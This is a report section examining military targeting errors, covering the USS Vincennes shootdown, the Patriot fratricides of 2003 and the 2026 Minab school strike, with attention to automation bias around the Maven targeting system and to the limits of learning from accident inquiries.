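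One objective directly addressed target misidentification and biases in judgement. To meet it, the Army reopened a school for "red teams", independent groups that look for flaws in a plan and for other explanations of the evidence. The Army then stopped funding the school's instructors. Under the same objective, the Joint Staff was to standardise the words officers use for degrees of certainty, but the inspectors doubted that its solution met the aim. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate can mislead if "probable" means 60% to an intelligence analyst and 90% to the officer who plans the strike.

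The Joint Staff disputed several of these findings and argued that one objective was complete. The department's policy chief said the department was obeying the law because the centre still had full-time staff, and he or she declined to draw up a plan for compliance. Both of the inspectors' recommendations remain unresolved. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). In July, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties, The Intercept (2026) reported in August. The policy chief expects to finish a review of the department's rules by the end of 2026.

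On the day the inspectors' findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States had no way to corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools. It could estimate its error rate by examining a random sample of strikes. If it examined 300 targets picked at random from the first day's 1,000 and found all of them correct, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If 15 of the 300 were wrong, the estimate would be 5%. Investigators could settle many of these cases without a visit by using satellite images, intercepted messages and witnesses. Even if the results stayed secret, commanders could use them to judge how far to trust the next list of targets.

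## Investigations of accidents and mistaken strikes

Even a reliable error rate does not show how a wrong judgement got past the people whose job was to catch it. Accident investigators study this case by case, sometimes with recordings and sworn testimony that journalists rarely get. This section examines three cases: the 1988 shootdown of an airliner by an American cruiser, the 2003 attacks on friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries, and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

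### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it fired two missiles at an approaching aircraft. The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, but it was an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings and the comments of two reviewers, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ship's Aegis system, which connects its radar to its weapons, had recorded what the consoles displayed, and Fogarty's team compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

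| Time | The aircraft, from the recordings | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | The radar detects it |
| 06:50 | Inside 40 miles | An operator reports an F-14, and a gun jams |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
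| 06:53 | 15 to 16 miles away | Shortly after 06:53:45, an operator first reports a descent |
| 06:54:05 | About 9 miles away, above 13,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

Time reported in 1988 that blame had fallen on the men and not on the machines. The recordings mostly support this, but the ship's displays did not all show the same information. The operators' consoles showed a steady climb. The large screens that the captain watched showed position, course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time.

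A separate indicator displayed the coded replies that aircraft send when a ship queries them. It showed one brief reply in a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only its assigned civil flight code, and the main radar system never registered the military code. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had left. The operator had set the indicator to that area, and it did not follow the airliner automatically.

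The crew then entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14. Crist writes that this formed a "positive, authoritative identification". Aegis could not recognise aircraft types, so the label was one operator's inference from a single signal. The rest of the crew, however, could now take it for an established fact. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else objected to the label.

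The false altitude came from the tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed track data to others by voice. He reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship by 1,000 feet per mile. At that rate, and at a speed of about 6 miles a minute, the aircraft would have lost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The recordings show that it gained roughly 500 feet in that time, so anyone who compared two readings could have seen that it was climbing.

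The officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air threats had a read-out directly in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that he had no reason to doubt operators he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved this officer, his best in air warfare, to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over coordinating the air picture. Crist thought that this change removed a double check on the operators' reports. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on what people told him. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently.

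Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between testimony and recordings. The report describes "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that an attack has begun reject or misperceive data that do not fit. The coordinator was worried that the captain would forget the aircraft, so he repeated his warnings whenever the voice circuit was free, and towards the end he was shouting.

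The crew's orders also made them more likely to treat the aircraft as hostile. After an Iraqi aircraft struck USS Stark in 1987, commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. A local directive also told ships to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Every airliner that took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both civil and military flights, therefore started with that label, and the crew had to find evidence to remove it. Crist had the directive corrected.

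The two reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. The timeline is consistent with both views, because the captain decided during the last 30 seconds of 06:53 and the reports of a descent began midway through that period. Checking the read-out would have corrected the altitude but would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner.

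Crowe also concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. That does not rule out a poor design, and he recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy planned to modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, and nobody faced disciplinary action.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

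The crew of the Vincennes formed a wrong belief even though their radar data were correct. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries gave their crews wrong labels for aircraft. Fox News reports that the batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Another Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

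The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry reconstructed the loss of the British aircraft, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, including many that Iraq was not known to have, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery's crew queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because its transponder had lost power.

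The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have exposed the error. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had good reason not to wait, because it believed a missile was heading for its radar.

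The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, examined all three incidents. It concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it.

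It still called Patriot a "substantial success", because the batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Counting the two aircraft, 18% of the 11 objects shot down were friendly. Yet two losses are a very low error rate among the thousands of coalition flights in the same airspace. The base rate explains the difference between the two rates, as it did for the detector over a city.

Neither Aegis nor Patriot used a modern trained network. People had written Patriot's criteria, so the British board could read them, see that they were too broad and ask for narrower ones. If a trained network were involved in a similar accident today, investigators might establish that its label was wrong without finding out which feature of the radar track had caused the error. The crew, however, would be in much the same position whether a written rule or a network had produced the label, with a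 minute to decide and no second source.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States. By late November, the Pentagon had published no findings, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), and the United States had not accepted responsibility.

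Most of what is publicly known about the American inquiry comes from unnamed officials who took part in it and spoke to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They say the coordinates were correct, but the military's records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been.

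Satellite images show that the school and the base formed one compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image of people in front of the building on 1 December 2025, three months before the strike.

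One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform also flagged old records that needed a new check, but commanders set these alerts aside because they were in a hurry. LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026) adds that the platform required a senior officer's approval before a flagged site could join the strike list. This requirement did not help, because senior officers gave their approval.

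Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites. This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but a building's occupants can also change. A recent image would have been enough to raise doubts about the school.

Specialists in civilian harm might also have noticed the school, but none reviewed the site. Central Command had cut its team of such specialists from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve them. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the school. In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter in which he objected that the school had been on "lists of verified targets".

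The UN mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. This is the wording of Article 57. The mission also said the failure went beyond negligence and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Minab's prosecutor gave the most detailed death toll for the school strike. In April he counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Amnesty also puts the total at 156, and Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, but in November Iran's mission to the UN gave 168 as the figure for children and teachers combined (Tehran Times, *Iran urges world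 to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*).

### What is known about the role of AI in Minab

Officials involved in the inquiry list over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old data, haste and staff cuts. The military's records wrongly identified the school as a base, and the officials do not claim that an AI system made this error. Staff loaded the incorrect record into the Maven Smart System with the other potential targets, and the site then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists, but much of this work now took several minutes.

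Some personnel at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. They apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which researchers who study automation bias call an error of omission. Maven's maker, Palantir, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work says that the function has already caught some anomalies, but does not say how many, or how many false alarms it raises.

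CNN's sources say that commanders set aside alerts about old data, while Bloomberg's sources describe people who relied on Maven to raise such alerts. Both accounts can be true if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform but not in Maven, or if different people saw them. The public accounts do not establish whether either of these happened, how Maven ranked the school, whether a language model was used, or whether the officers who approved the strike could see the age of the record. A link from the target to its source and date, as described earlier for summaries, would have shown that the data was old, but it would have helped only if someone was prepared to act on it.

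### What investigators can miss

An inquiry usually starts because something went badly wrong. When a crew doubts a label, checks the altitude and holds fire, there is rarely a report, so a collection of inquiries contains almost no errors that people caught. For example, the day before the Vincennes fired, USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 that seemed threatening, and no board examined what the Halsey's crew had done well.

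Causes are hard to establish from accidents alone. Suppose investigators study ten accidents and find that the crew was exhausted in nine. If crews were also exhausted on 90% of all watches, exhaustion did not raise the risk. If they were exhausted on only 30%, an accident was 21 times as likely on an exhausted watch as on a rested one. The ten accident reports would be the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires data on ordinary watches, which armed forces could collect by recording near misses and recommendations that officers rejected.

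Hindsight can also mislead readers. A reader who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner notices the altitude at once, but on the day it was one number among many. The recordings show what the read-out displayed, but not where anyone was looking. If the aircraft had been an F-14 on an attack run, the same officer's trust in his operators would probably have looked like good teamwork. Crist criticised the officer for not checking, but accepted that the captain could not have foreseen the effect of moving the officer to another seat.

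The Stark case also illustrates a problem with learning from single accidents. After the ship failed to stop an attack, commanders got clearer authority to fire early. A year later, the Vincennes fired too early. Investigators who study one failure tend to recommend measures against that kind of error, which may make the opposite error more likely, just as lowering a detector's threshold after it misses a target makes false alarms more likely.

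Investigators may also lack independence. Fogarty was a senior staff officer at Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the Gulf. Crowe's first public account of the shootdown was wrong about the aircraft's speed, altitude and flight path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, and he then reviewed the report that corrected him. Fogarty's inquiry is more credible because it contradicted such a senior officer, but Fogarty had no access to the airliner's black box or wreckage, which only Iran could provide.

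The main obstacle in the Minab case is that the findings are not public. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a House bill that would require the Pentagon to submit the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might not start for a long time. Until the report is public, outsiders have to rely on people who chose to talk and on a company that has an interest in defending its product.

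### What the cases add to experiments

Experimenters usually vary one or two things at a time to measure the effect of each. The West Point cadets had only a few seconds for each aircraft, but they were not under fire, had no superior waiting for an answer and had no standing order to assume the worst. The accident reports describe several such pressures acting together.

One pressure can weaken every safeguard at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong target has to get past four independent checks, each of which normally catches 80% of errors. The chance that it passes all four is 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600. If an order to deliver 1,000 targets quickly makes each check catch only 40%, the chance rises to 0.6⁴, or about 1 in 8. Each check misses three times as many errors as before, but 81 times as many wrong targets get through all four. Officials described the failure at Minab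 similarly, as an accumulation of smaller decisions made under the same time pressure.

Rank also matters, but the military experiments described earlier barely address it because participants judged each case alone. On the Vincennes, the error passed up the chain of command when an experienced officer repeated what Crist called the judgement of "one or two second class petty officers". At Minab, the decision to ignore a warning came from senior commanders, and junior staff would have found it hard to insist on a new check of a site that their superiors had already approved. A second opinion would have helped in either case only if the second person had looked at the evidence and had the standing to object.

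Researchers could test these explanations in a ship simulator, where crews would track a climbing aircraft while a colleague reports over the intercom that it is descending. Some crews would also have to fight off gunboats, some would see the aircraft labelled "assumed enemy" from the start, and some would hear the report from a superior instead of a junior operator. Researchers could count how many crews check the altitude before they fire, to measure the effect of each pressure and whether the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.
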